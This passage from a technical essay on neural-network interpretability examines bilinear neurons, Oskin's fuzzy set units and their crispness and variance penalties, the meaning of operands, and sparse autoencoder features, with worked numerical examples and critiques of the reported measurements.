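In another OLMo neuron, one write vector has several roles. When the activation is positive, the neuron suppresses "again", often at punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". When it is weakly negative, the neuron promotes "again" where the word would fit, such as after "once". The neuron also has strongly negative activations on text with no obvious link to "again". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that interference between overlapping directions causes these activations, and that the neuron then corrects the interference. They chose this neuron and five others from the last layers because they expected them to be interpretable, and they warn that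 their interpretations may not apply to more polysemantic neurons.

### Removing the gate's curve

A bilinear neuron is a gated neuron without the SiLU, so its activation is (w · x)(v · x), where w and v are its read vectors. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models built this way reached the same loss as standard gated ones when trained for the same time, and a marginally worse loss when trained on the same amount of data.

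The advantage is that one can analyse a bilinear layer exactly from its weights. Pick any direction in the output. The layer's output in that direction is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and standard linear algebra turns this into a sum of squares:

output = Σ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)²

The eᵢ are perpendicular input directions and the λᵢ are their weights. Squares can produce an "and", because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. If a is 1 and b is 0, the two squares cancel. If both are 1, only the first remains and the result is 1.

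Pearce and colleagues found a circuit like this in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. When it receives both negation words such as "not" and inputs that promote words such as "bad", it promotes words such as "good" instead. Neither kind of input has much effect alone. An approximation using two directions, with weights of 0.62 and −0.66, had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's actual activation. They say they cherry-picked this circuit. But in three models, they also found that two directions were enough to approximate most output features with a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs on which the feature was active.

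This describes exactly how the layer combines its inputs, but doesn't make the inputs monosemantic. Each direction in the negation circuit responds to both sentiment and negation, and Pearce and colleagues note that a direction isn't guaranteed to have only one meaning.

A single bilinear neuron is also hard to interpret as "A and B". Two strongly negative readings produce the same activation as two strongly positive ones, so the neuron can fire when both properties are absent. Neither reading has a natural scale, because doubling w and halving v leaves every activation unchanged.

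### Fuzzy set units

Oskin's fuzzy set units, introduced in June 2026, avoid both problems by passing each operand through a sigmoid before multiplying:

A = σ(w_a · x), B = σ(w_b · x)

first output: A × B ("A and B")

second output: A × (1 − B) ("A and not B")

Each output has its own write vector. The name comes from fuzzy logic, where something can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1.

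Suppose that A detects French text and B detects questions (an invented example). On a certain token, w_a · x is 3 and w_b · x is −2. Then:

A = σ(3) ≈ 0.953

B = σ(−2) ≈ 0.119

A × B ≈ 0.114

A × (1 − B) ≈ 0.839

The pair adds 0.114 times the first write vector and 0.839 times the second to the residual stream, so it mainly contributes the vector for "French and not a question". If w_b · x were 2 instead of −2, B would be 0.881 and the two outputs would swap values.

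Reversing the sign of w_b and exchanging the two write vectors gives a pair that behaves identically, but whose second operand detects the absence of questions. One interpreter could describe an output as "French and not a question" and another as "French and a statement", and both would be right. An "and not" in the formula is therefore no evidence that the network has learned a concept of negation.

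The two outputs always add up to A, so a pair gives later layers only one independent feature (A) and one product. Two GELU neurons with the same number of weights would provide two independent features. Oskin thinks this explains a small loss in grammar. In a model that gave a quarter of each feed-forward layer's budget to set units, perplexity was close to the baseline's (19.11 against 19.00), but accuracy on a grammar test was lower (78.8 percent against 80.7). After a second pass through the training data, the grammar gap widened from 1.9 points to 3.3.

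The rest of the layer was ordinary GELU neurons, which seem to keep training stable. Models with up to half the budget in set units trained normally. A model with three-quarters failed abruptly after about 136,000 steps, and one with only set units failed after about 16,000.

A unit also does not always perform the operation in its formula. If B is ½ on every input, both outputs equal A/2, and the pair acts as an ordinary detector with one operand. In three versions of the model that also had units for tracking earlier tokens, 43 to 49 percent of the set units had an operand that barely varied. The formula shows which operations are possible, but identifying the one a unit performs requires measuring its operands.

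### The attention version

In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin applies the same idea to attention. The simpler version, described earlier, passes each value channel through a sigmoid. The other splits a head's value channels into two halves, A and B, and combines them into A × B and A × (1 − B), using no more weights than an ordinary head. The head then averages the results over the tokens it attends to.

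Because the multiplication comes before the averaging, A and B have to be present at the same token. Suppose a head gives equal weight to two tokens, one with A = 1 and B = 0, and the other with A = 0 and B = 1. A × B is zero at both, so the average is zero, even though the text contains both properties. An attention unit of this kind can detect a French question word, but not a French word in one place and a question mark in another.

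Averaging also turns crisp values into intermediate ones. If A × B is 1 at one of the two tokens and 0 at the other, the head passes on 0.5. Oskin measures crispness before this step, so a value channel measured as crisp may still have an intermediate effect on the residual stream.

### Why the operands are bounded and the write is free

Bounding an operand gives its values a fixed interpretation. "Not B" can be written as 1 − B only because B has a maximum of 1. A bound also prevents training from lowering a penalty on large values by rescaling alone. Without a bound, training could shrink a value to a tenth of its size and make the write vector ten times longer, which would lower the penalty without changing what the unit does. With a sigmoid, a value can approach zero only if the unit switches off.

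Some evidence suggests that bounds also help with computation. Oskin trained small feed-forward networks on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With a single layer, fuzzy set units solved strings of up to 8 bits, compared with 6 for GELU neurons and 2 for unbounded bilinear ones. With four layers, the bilinear networks also reached 8 bits. For language models, *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tested a gate that rises to a peak and then returns to zero. Its results differed from the standard gate's by only about 0.1 percent in two small models, better in one and worse in the other. However, the other reading in those neurons was unbounded.

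Oskin first tried to make attention heads readable by requiring each head's output to line up with entries in the vocabulary, so anyone could see which words it promoted. The value channels stopped responding to the input, because a head could lower the loss by promoting words in proportion to how common they are, which requires only a constant. Removing the constraint eliminated this shortcut, but it also meant that a unit's output need not correspond to any recognisable group of words. A unit can therefore be crisp even if its output is hard to name.

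### The selective count

The selective count is the share of channels that are both crisp and contextual on held-out text. As defined earlier, a channel is crisp if more than half of its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and contextual if its variance is at least 0.003.

An operand is within 0.1 of either end only when its reading is above about 2.2 or below about −2.2. In the worked example, A is therefore crisp on that token, but B, at 0.119, is slightly too far from 0.

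A channel can fail in two ways. Oskin's *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* calls a channel constant if it is crisp but its variance is too low, and fuzzy if it isn't crisp. *Legible-by-Construction* calls an attention channel constant whenever its variance is too low, even if it is stuck at ½. The two papers agree on which channels pass, but their figures for constant channels can differ.

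The two papers also apply the count to different quantities. For attention, *Legible-by-Construction* uses the combined values, A × B and A × (1 − B), while the later paper uses the operands A and B. (Both use the operands for feed-forward units.) The choice makes a large difference because multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1 gives a smaller number. If A and B are both 0.3, neither is crisp, but their product, 0.09, is crisp. Multiplying can also turn two crisp values into one that isn't crisp, as when A and B are both 0.92 and their product is about 0.85.

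In one attention design, with every head using set operations and a penalty only on large operand values, 60 percent of the combined channels were selective, but only 32 percent of individual operand values were crisp. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know what A and B mean. The later paper's figure of 50 percent for attention measures operands, so it isn't comparable to the 60 percent and doesn't show a decline.

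### Why training for crispness alone produces dead units

To make operands crisp, Oskin adds a penalty proportional to v(1 − v) for every operand value v. This is largest at ½ and zero at 0 and 1. The average penalty for one operand depends only on the mean μ and the variance of its values. Since v(1 − v) = v − v²,

E[v(1 − v)] = E[v] − E[v²]

The variance is E[v²] − μ², so E[v²] = var + μ². Substituting this gives

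E[v(1 − v)] = μ − μ² − var = μ(1 − μ) − var

Four kinds of operand show what follows:

| Operand | Mean | Variance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully on for half of tokens, otherwise off | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fully on for 1% of tokens, otherwise off | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Always off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always at ½ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The identity shows that the penalty is the same for a working detector as for an operand that is always off, so it gives no reason to prefer the detector. For a given mean, lowering the penalty requires a higher variance, so the identity doesn't quite support Oskin's conclusion that the penalty effectively minimises variance.

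Training so often ends at the constant more because of how the values move during training. The penalty pushes each value towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Suppose an operand is 0.2 on most tokens and 0.4 on the ones it detects. The penalty pushes both values towards 0, and the difference between them disappears unless the language-modelling loss pulls the 0.4 upwards strongly enough. Recovery is then slow because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends. Its slope at an output of 0.99 is about a twenty-fifth of its slope at ½, so training signals have little effect on the operand.

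In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, only 2 percent of feed-forward operands were selective under this penalty, as mentioned earlier. The penalty also lowered the selective share in attention from 27 to 20 percent. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 240, compared with 153 when the feed-forward operands had no penalty.

The collapse isn't always so severe. In *Legible-by-Construction*, two models were trained with the crispness penalty alone. The one that gave set units a quarter of the layer's budget kept 25 percent of its feed-forward operands selective, and the one that gave them half kept 11 percent, but about 70 percent of the operands in each were constant.

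### The variance floor and the learned gate

Oskin's repair adds a second penalty, for operands that vary too little:

penalty = λ × average over operands of ReLU(1 − var / 0.003)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is full for an operand with no variance, half at a variance of 0.0015, and zero at 0.003 or above. It has to start with the first training step because dead operands recover so slowly.

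A further change lets each unit mix its set operation with an ordinary GELU neuron:

output = α × (set operation) + (1 − α) × GELU(w_a · x)

The network learns α for each unit, starting from about 0.9, and a gradually increasing penalty discourages it from relying on the GELU part. The results were:

| | Crispness penalty alone | Variance floor added | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward operands that are selective | 2% | 25% | 78% |
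| Attention operands that are selective | 20% | 45% | 50% |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 240 | 144 | 143 |
| Grammar test accuracy | 78.2% | 81.9% | 80.9% |

Oskin also applied the variance floor to the feed-forward operands alone and to the attention operands alone. Each recovered most of the lost quality, but the selective count rose mainly in the operands that had the floor. A model can therefore have good perplexity while many of its operands are dead.

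The 78 percent describes the operands, and the units that contain them are less purely logical than that figure suggests. The average α was 0.81, and only a fifth of the units had an α above 0.9. The GELU part can also contribute more than its share of the weight, because it has no upper limit. In the French example with α at 0.8, the set operation "A and not B" contributes 0.8 × 0.839, or 0.67, and the GELU part contributes 0.2 × 3.0, or 0.60, assuming that nothing rescales either part. Nearly half of the output would then come from a term that does not depend on B. Oskin estimates that set operations account for 87 percent of the computation, but that estimate weights each unit's α by the length of its write vector, not by how large the two parts are on real text.

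This weakens the case for treating these units as known operations where only the operands are unknown. Anyone interpreting the learned-gate model also has to check how much of a unit's output on a given input comes from the set operation.

### What the count misses

A perfectly crisp detector can fail the test if it fires too rarely. If it is fully on for a fraction p of tokens and fully off for the rest, its variance is p(1 − p), which is below 0.003 whenever p is less than about 0.3 percent. A detector for a topic that appears on one token in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001, so it counts as constant. Many recognisable features of text, including individual names and phrases such as "social security", are probably rarer than this.

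The variance floor builds the same bias into training. An operand that detects one feature, and fires on one token in a thousand, receives two-thirds of the full penalty. If it instead responded to four unrelated features of that frequency that never occurred together, it would fire on 0.4 percent of tokens and receive no penalty. Training with the floor could therefore produce operands that combine rare features. This is a prediction from the formula, and testing it would require comparing the meanings of operands trained with and without the floor.

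Polysemantic units can easily exceed the minimum variance. For example, an operand might be fully on for five unrelated kinds of input, each making up 1 percent of tokens with no overlap, and fully off otherwise. It would fire on 5 percent of tokens, giving it a variance of 0.0475, almost 16 times the minimum. An operand with only one of those meanings would pass by a smaller margin, but the count does not distinguish one meaning from five.

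An operand can even pass without ever switching on. For example, an operand whose value is 0.05 on 60 percent of tokens and 0.2 on the rest has more than half of its values within 0.1 of zero and a variance of 0.0054. *Legible-by-Construction* also reports the percentage of operand values above 0.9, which partly guards against this. In the attention design where 60 percent of combined channels were selective, only 2.2 percent of operand values exceeded 0.9.

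Oskin also warns that the variance threshold can make the count of crisp operands unstable. Training pushes the variance of many crisp operands to just above 0.003, with an average of about three to five times that figure. A small drift can then move many of them across the threshold at once, changing the count by tens of percentage points between checkpoints even though the operands remain about as crisp as before. Oskin therefore reports the count only at the end of training, together with the average share of values within 0.1 of either end, which is much more stable and is about 90 percent in the learned-gate model.

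The language models behind these results all have about 125 million parameters, and Oskin trained each configuration from a single random starting point. The rise from 2 to 25 percent is no larger than the swings Oskin describes between checkpoints, so the count alone is weak evidence that the variance floor works, though the large improvement in perplexity strengthens the case. The rise to 78 percent is harder to attribute to such swings, but it needs to be repeated with other starting points and in larger models.

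## What the operands of fuzzy set units respond to

The selective count doesn't distinguish an operand with one meaning from an operand with five. That requires examining what switches each operand on, which Oskin did in four papers between June and September 2026. Much of the evidence describes whole units or the vectors they write, and only some of it describes the operands.

### How many units use both operands

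In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin searched a model for units that really combine two inputs. To qualify, a unit's operand A had to be on for only a small share of tokens, and its operand B had to be high for some of those tokens and low for others. Fewer than ten units in the twelve-layer model qualified, almost all of them in the first layer.

Oskin scored each of that layer's 257 active units by how well B separated the tokens that A picked out, and 221 scored below 0.02. Only eight scored 0.10 or more, and none reached 0.30. In the seventh layer, five units were active, and B had almost no effect in any of them. Units where B has so little effect are in effect the one-operand detectors described earlier.

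In the clearest exception, A is on for 8.5 percent of tokens, mostly commas, full stops, line breaks and "the". The "A and B" output keeps those tokens, while "A and not B" picks out words such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo". So A must respond to some names as well as to punctuation and common words, which makes it polysemantic by most standards. B separates the two kinds, so each output is easier to describe than A. Other readable units responded to sentence and line boundaries, or separated code syntax from the names in the code. Oskin describes most of the remaining operands as distributed and polysemantic.

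Oskin also argues from averages that only the first layer uses both operands. A × B averaged 0.134 in that layer and between 0.013 and 0.040 in the deeper layers listed. But these averages can't show that the first layer is special, because A's average fell by a similar factor, from 0.286 to between 0.027 and 0.076. In every layer listed, A × B was about half of A, as it would be if B were always ½. The search through individual units does suggest that the first layer is special.

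The shortage of two-operand units may be due more to the task than to the design. When Oskin trained the same kind of unit on parity, which rewards multiplication, the share of units using both operands rose from 0.6 percent to 47.5 percent just as the networks learned to solve the problem. Predicting the next word seems to reward using both operands much less.

### What the readable units seem to detect

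The only estimate for attention is the rough one mentioned earlier from *Legible-by-Construction*, that about half of the sampled selective channels have a clear theme. One of these fired on "businesses", "taxes" and "concerns", and another on "everyone", "users" and "politicians". The rest were more like the one that fires on "regardless", "going", "the" and "not". That channel comes from a model whose attention heads use set operations, and Oskin classified its channels by the combined output rather than by A or B. The odd mixture could therefore come from either operand or from the way they combine.

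Oskin labelled each channel by reading the text that activated it most strongly. The models hadn't trained on that text, but the paper reports no test of whether the labels predict where channels fire in other text. It also doesn't report how often random directions seem to have a theme. In BERT, they seemed to have one as often as neurons did, so "about half" may be too high. It could also be too low if some of the puzzling channels track something that a list of four words doesn't reveal.

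In a later model from the same paper, Oskin found that listing a channel's most active tokens tended to produce common words like "the", whatever the channel was. When the list included only tokens on which the channel was decisively on, most of the deeper heads showed grammatical patterns, such as determiners or pronouns, and some had recognisable content, such as place names, periods of time or quantities. Those content labels describe the most content-rich channel in each head, so they are not typical.

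The feed-forward units that Oskin lists seem to respond more to grammatical categories. One responds to "if", "whether" and "when", another to "less", "more" and "faster", and others to negations or to forms of "have". Oskin picked the most engaged units, which may be easier to interpret than the rest. When Oskin examined operands separately and corrected for word frequency, the operands fell into broad groups: determiners and possessives, negations, conjunctions, modal verbs such as "might", and forms of "to be". Oskin still doesn't consider the operands monosemantic.

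When the model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", one of the main contributors is a unit in the last layer that promotes superlatives. Oskin labels both of its operands as determiner detectors, and its operation is "A and not B". Given that operation, the labels must be too coarse, because nothing can be both a determiner and not a determiner. Perhaps A responds to "the" and B to "a" and "some", which would fit the unit's role because English superlatives usually follow "the". Oskin doesn't propose this explanation, and checking it would require the operands' values on individual determiners.

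### Why a name for the write doesn't describe the operand

A detector's write can be a misleading guide to what the detector responds to. In an extended version of the June model, one detector responds to comparatives and promotes "than", which often follows them. Oskin found that its average value was 0.55 to 0.64 on "more" and "less", but 0.05 on "than". Three others work the same way. One responds to "made" and promotes "by", another responds to "turning" and promotes "into", and the third responds to "neither" and promotes "nor".

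These detectors belong to an extra block of units that carry a signal forward from recent tokens, fading by half in about 1.5 tokens. They are not A or B operands, but each one computes its value as an operand does, by passing a single reading of the residual stream through a sigmoid, so the same mistake is possible with operands.

The check rules out one wrong description but doesn't fully establish the right one. An average of 0.6 could mean that the detector is fully on for 60 percent of occurrences or partly on for all of them, and it would be crisp only in the first case. The averages also don't show what else the detector fires on. The best evidence that comparatives are a real category for these models is that several of them have similar units, including the feed-forward unit for "less", "more" and "faster".

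The same distinction applies to the figures given earlier from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, which reports that 38.7 percent of units can be named directly and 65.3 percent with a learned lens (the trained correction for each layer). These percentages don't measure how many operands have a known meaning, because a unit's name comes from its write vector. Giving the unit a different write vector would change its name without changing its operands.

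In one layer, the learned lens raised the share of nameable units from 15 to 73 percent, although the operands were the same in both measurements. In the last layer, only about 10 percent of units were nameable and the lens made little difference, because the residual stream there is already close to the vocabulary's coordinates. Oskin thinks the units in that layer make fine adjustments to many words at once. They could do so in response to a coherent kind of input.

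The percentages also measure different things. The 38.7 percent is 7,131 out of 18,432, which matches the number of operand pairs in a model of this size. There are twice as many operands as pairs, and each pair has two write vectors, one for "A and B" and one for "A and not B", so even a good name for one of those vectors couldn't be assigned to A or B alone. Oskin calls the nameable units a subset of the selective ones, but the definitions don't guarantee this, because a unit with an operand that stays at 0.99 could still write a recognisable group of words.

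### What single units can detect

Oskin also started from the other end, by choosing a feature and looking for the unit that detects it best. The features were five surface properties of tokens, and the units were "A and B" outputs in the eleventh layer:

| Token feature | Best single unit | Best weighted sum of all the units |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Punctuation | 0.86 | 0.91 |
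| Start of a word | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Capitalised word | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Each score is the probability that a random token with the feature gets a higher value than a random token without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Oskin measured the scores on held-out tokens, which makes them a fairer test than reading lists of examples. By this measure, a single unit does about as well as the whole group at detecting simple features.

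These scores don't show that the unit has one meaning, because they don't depend on how rare the feature is. Suppose 2 percent of tokens are digits, and the unit's values on digits and on other tokens follow bell curves of the same width. With a score of 0.97, a threshold low enough to include 90 percent of the digits would also include about 8 percent of the other tokens, so fewer than one in five tokens above the threshold would be digits. The evidence for the line-break unit is more convincing, because a score of 1.00 means that almost no other tokens reach the values the unit takes on line breaks.

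More abstract features seem harder to find in single units. Removing any one "A and B" output had almost no effect on the model's loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats (a unit of prediction error). To see how this effect was distributed, Oskin replaced these outputs, one layer at a time, with an approximation built from a limited number of independent directions. That number is the approximation's rank. In the first layer, a rank of 4 recovered 95 percent of the effect, with about 180 units repeating each of a few operations. In the tenth and eleventh layers, recovery took a rank of about 256. Oskin concludes that early layers make many copies of a few simple operations, while late layers spread abstract concepts over groups of 15 to 40 units.

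The rise in rank doesn't establish the second half of that conclusion. If 256 units each had one clean meaning and wrote in different directions, the rank would also be 256. As further evidence, Oskin reports that the best single unit correlated at only 0.4 to 0.7 with each direction in the late layers, against more than 0.9 in the first layer. But directions chosen to reconstruct a layer efficiently can mix clean features. For example, if two independent units are equally active and the reconstruction uses their sum and difference, each unit correlates at about 0.71 with either direction, even if it has only one meaning. Rank is better understood as a measure of how many different things a layer writes than of how many things an operand means.

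The same experiment gives another reason to distrust lists of strong activations. In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74 to 90 percent of the variation in these units' activity, but in the eleventh layer, restoring that pattern alone recovered only 3.7 percent of the lost performance. Someone who labels units by the inputs that activate them most strongly may therefore be describing activity that contributes little to the model's performance. In the June model, Oskin avoided this problem by removing a feature's direction from the first layer's entire output. Removing the direction that separates function words from content words hurt performance 148 times as much as removing a random direction. Removing the single unit that tracks this feature had almost no effect, because other units carry it too.

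### Why independent operands can still have several meanings

If many units carry the same feature, one remedy is to penalise them for doing so. Oskin retrained the most readable model with a penalty on the correlation R between every pair of operands in a layer:

penalty = λ × average of R² over all pairs

λ sets the strength. At the strongest setting, the average size of the correlations fell from 0.51 to 0.016, and the model predicted text as well as before.

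Concepts were much easier to edit in the new model. In the original model, changing a concept meant editing a group of units that fired together, typically 562 of them, and the side effects grew with the strength of the edit. In the new model the concept was in one unit, and the side effects were about a hundred times smaller. However, the share of operands that were selective fell from about 78 to 62 percent, and was as low as 52 percent at an intermediate setting.

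There is little reason to expect this penalty to produce operands with one meaning, because it only discourages operands from sharing meanings with one another. Two perfect detectors of French text have a correlation of 1, so the penalty pushes them to respond to different inputs. But suppose one operand fires on cats and taxes, and another fires on cars and guitar chords. If those topics are rare and unrelated, the two operands are almost uncorrelated, so the penalty has almost no effect on them even though each has two meanings.

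Oskin's measurements of the wiring fit this. On average, the number of units reading from each concept fell from 21 to 1.4, but the number of separate ingredients needed to reconstruct a unit's input rose from about 2 to 15. Many ingredients can still form a single idea. For example, one unit in the new model combines various inputs into something like "how much" or "how far". But these results don't suggest that the operands became simpler.

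### Operands with a meaning chosen in advance

Another way to study an operand is to assign it a meaning. Oskin replaced the two read vectors of a unit in the seventh layer and left the unit's operation unchanged. The new vector for A was the difference between the average residual stream in contexts that mentioned "king" and the average in contexts that didn't. Oskin made the vector for B in the same way, using "France".

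On held-out contexts, A responded to "king", B responded to "France", and "A and B" responded only when both were mentioned, with a highest value of 0.35. When either word was missing, the value was reported as exactly zero. A product of two sigmoids is always positive, so the value must have been too small to register. The peak is only 0.35 because both operands have to be high at the same token, and "king" and "France" are different tokens. When the model reaches the second word, the residual stream contains only partial information about the first.

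These are the only operands in the July papers whose intended meanings are known beforehand. The experiment shows that the operation follows its formula when the operands respond as intended. But it compared only contexts with both words, either word or neither, so it can't show what else the operands respond to, such as whether A also responds to "queen" or B to "Belgium".

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin gave operand B a read vector for a chosen token and left A's learned read vector unchanged. Across twelve units in every layer, "A and B" fired five times as often where the token was present as where it was absent, and "A and not B" never fired where the token was present. The model's loss rose only from 3.156 to 3.157. An interpreter who did this would have just one operand in each unit left to identify.

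An ordinary neuron can compute "and" by adding two inputs and subtracting a threshold, as the small networks showed. The July paper therefore goes too far when it presents the king-and-France edit as something an ordinary neuron can't express because it has only one read vector. Oskin's later experiments support this. The task was to promote a word only at a certain token, and only if another token had appeared among the previous 48. Set units succeeded in 31 of 90 attempts, and ordinary GELU neurons with a raised threshold succeeded in 28. However, the second operand helped keep a set unit's write out of places where it wasn't wanted.

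### How two operands divide the work

Few of the June units made much use of B, but results from a later set-operator model were more encouraging. Oskin checked how well each operand's weights predict its eight strongest drivers, as in the earlier comparison of training runs. The agreement was 69 to 72 percent for A and 65 to 69 percent for B, compared with 34 to 38 percent for ordinary GELU neurons. Plain sigmoid units scored 67 to 71 percent, so most of the improvement seems to come from the sigmoid rather than the set operation.

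An operand's triggers may be unrelated to each other even if one can predict them from its weights. An operand that responds to "cat", "car" and "tax" would get a perfect score if its weights predicted those three words.

To test what B adds, Oskin ran a second experiment that took the 40 tokens that drive each unit's A most strongly and split them by whether B was high or low. Similarity within the groups, measured on vocabulary vectors, was 0.0166 (31 percent) higher than in the full set of 40, while a random split into groups of the same sizes raised it by only 0.0002. So B tends to split the tokens that drive A into more coherent groups, as it did in the unit that separated commas from "Nintendo".

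The groups were still loose, since a rise of 0.0166 that amounts to 31 percent implies a starting similarity of only about 0.054. Oskin says B divides the tokens by a distinction reflected in the vocabulary vectors, which a person might not be able to name. The result also doesn't show how far apart B's high and low values were, so B might sort the tokens correctly and still have little effect on the output.

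The same paper comes closest to scoring a description. Oskin described each component with six tokens, derived from what its inputs carry, and checked whether the component measurably fires on at least one of them. In the set-operator model, the descriptions passed this test for 51 percent of the 394 components whose own write didn't point to the predicted word. Descriptions assembled from elsewhere in the same model passed for 16 percent. The difference is evidence that the descriptions contain information, but matching one token in six is an easy test to pass, and the descriptions covered only 17 percent of what components respond to. They also describe whole components, so they can't show whether A or B has one meaning.

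### Is the remaining problem smaller?

Oskin claims a "strictly smaller problem", but how much this helps an interpreter depends on how the operands' meanings overlap. If A fires on cats and cars, B fires on cars and taxes, and each input is about only one of these, then "A and B" can mean only cars and "A and not B" can mean only cats. Each output therefore has one meaning even though both operands are polysemantic. If cats and cars are equally common, an interpreter who sees A fire has one bit of uncertainty about the topic, but has none after seeing "A and B" fire.

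Other combinations work out less well:

| A fires on | B fires on | "A and B" can mean | "A and not B" can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats, cars | cars, taxes | cars | cats |
| cats, cars | cats, cars | cats or cars | nothing |
| cats, cars | questions, headings | four combinations, such as a question about cats | cats or cars, outside questions and headings |
| cats, cars | nothing in particular (stuck at ½) | cats or cars, at half strength | cats or cars, at half strength |

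In the third row, the meanings multiply because a text can have a topic and a grammatical form at the same time. The bottom row describes most of the active first-layer units in the June model. For these units, knowing the operation gains almost nothing.

Even the favourable case is less tidy if topics can occur together. In the language of logic, "A and B" becomes

(cats or cars) and (cars or taxes) = cars, or (cats and taxes)

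A passage about the tax treatment of cat breeders would switch the unit on without mentioning a car. If each topic appeared independently in 1 percent of inputs, about 99 percent of the unit's firings would still involve cars. That share would fall if cats and taxes tended to occur together.

The correlation between A and B is weak evidence of which case is common. If cats, cars and taxes each made up 1 percent of inputs and never overlapped, the operands in the favourable case would have a correlation of about 0.49. Oskin found a median correlation near zero in three extended versions of the June model, so narrow operands that share one of their meanings seem to be unusual in those models. But B can still help distinguish A's meanings when the correlation is low. Suppose B is on for half of all inputs, including everything about cars and nothing about cats. Its correlation with A is then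 zero, but it separates A's two meanings perfectly.

Knowing the operation saves the most work in that arrangement, because B affects the output only when A is on and an interpreter can ignore what B does everywhere else. B might respond to hundreds of unrelated things across a text collection and still make a simple distinction among the inputs that turn A on. Oskin's method takes advantage of this by listing A's triggers and then sorting them by B.

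The claim that the problem is strictly smaller is harder to defend for a whole layer. An operand is the sigmoid of one reading of the residual stream, so explaining it is much like explaining an ordinary neuron. A baseline layer has 3,072 neurons, and a layer made entirely of set units with the same number of weights has 1,536 pairs, or 3,072 operands. The interpreter therefore has the same number of read vectors to explain in either layer.

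An operand can also contain logic of its own. Suppose operand A's reading is 4 for French text plus 4 for a question, minus a constant 6. With only one of the two present, the reading is −2 and A is about 0.12. With both present, the reading is 2 and A is about 0.88. A is then roughly computing "French and a question". The designer knows from the unit's formula how A and B combine, but not which combination of features produces A.

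Knowing the operation is most useful when we have a reliable description of what both operands respond to, and when B varies over the inputs that activate A. We can then read the unit's possible meanings directly from the operation, and we can sometimes find labels that contradict each other, as with the two determiner detectors. But knowing the operation doesn't tell us what the operands respond to, and Oskin's papers do not yet contain a description that predicts where an individual trained operand will and won't fire on unseen text.

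## Sparse autoencoder features that mix meanings at weaker activations

Oskin tries to make a model's own units readable. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders leave the model unchanged and look for single meanings in the entries of the autoencoder's dictionary. They usually call these entries features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder takes in a vector x of activations from one layer, such as the values of its feed-forward neurons. An encoder turns x into a list f, usually much longer, with one number per entry. A decoder then rebuilds x from that list as well as it can:

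encoder: f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

W_e and W_d are trained weights, and b_e and b_d are trained offsets. Like a neuron, each entry has a read vector (a row of W_e) and a write vector (a column of W_d). The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises the total activation, which keeps most entries at zero on any one input. The write vectors all have length 1, so training can't reduce the second penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the write vectors to compensate.

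Suppose a single entry f has to supply an amount a along its write vector. With the sparsity penalty λf, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. In this ideal case, the penalty removes the weakest activations, and any that survive reduce the reconstruction error by more than the penalty they add. But a real encoder calculates every entry in a single pass and doesn't search for the combination with the lowest loss, so an entry can also be weakly active just because x happens to overlap with its read vector.

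Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would undo superposition. If a model stores thousands of features in overlapping directions and only a few are present at once, the dictionary that represents activations accurately with the fewest active entries might have one entry per feature. Instead of a single neuron that responds to both cats and cars, there would be one entry for cats and another for cars.

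Training a language model to use very few neurons at a time, instead of training an autoencoder on its activations, can still leave the neurons polysemantic, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They explain why with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model gets that kind right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that is fully on for two different meanings. Under squared error, which autoencoders are trained on, the same guesses score 0.5 in both cases, so this advantage disappears.

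### One entry at every level of activation

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer language model with 512 feed-forward neurons. They used 8 billion vectors of neuron activations to train autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, and mostly studied one with 4,096. Researchers have since trained autoencoders on models with billions of parameters, but this early study remains useful because the team examined features across their whole range of activation.

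One of those features responds to Arabic script. The team scored each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in text generally, then compared the scores with the feature's activation. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises to 98 percent where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25 percent where the feature is barely active. No single neuron matches this feature. The neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small fraction of what that neuron fires on.

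Arabic text accounts for 25 percent of the feature's weakest activations, about 190 times its share of the data. If the activation reflects how likely the text is to be Arabic, most of the weakest activations should fall on other text, so the remaining 75 percent don't by themselves prove that the feature has mixed meanings. They would suggest a graded detector if they fell on other non-Latin scripts, and further meanings if they fell on recipes and legal contracts.

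A Hebrew feature from the same dictionary fires weakly on other things, especially other languages with their own scripts, which is roughly what a graded detector would do. A feature for DNA sequences often fires weakly where the team's automatic test found no DNA. But in all but two of the disagreements the team displayed, the text did involve DNA, written in a way the test didn't allow for, such as with a space between groups of letters. Some of the apparent mixing at weak activations is therefore due to errors in the test.

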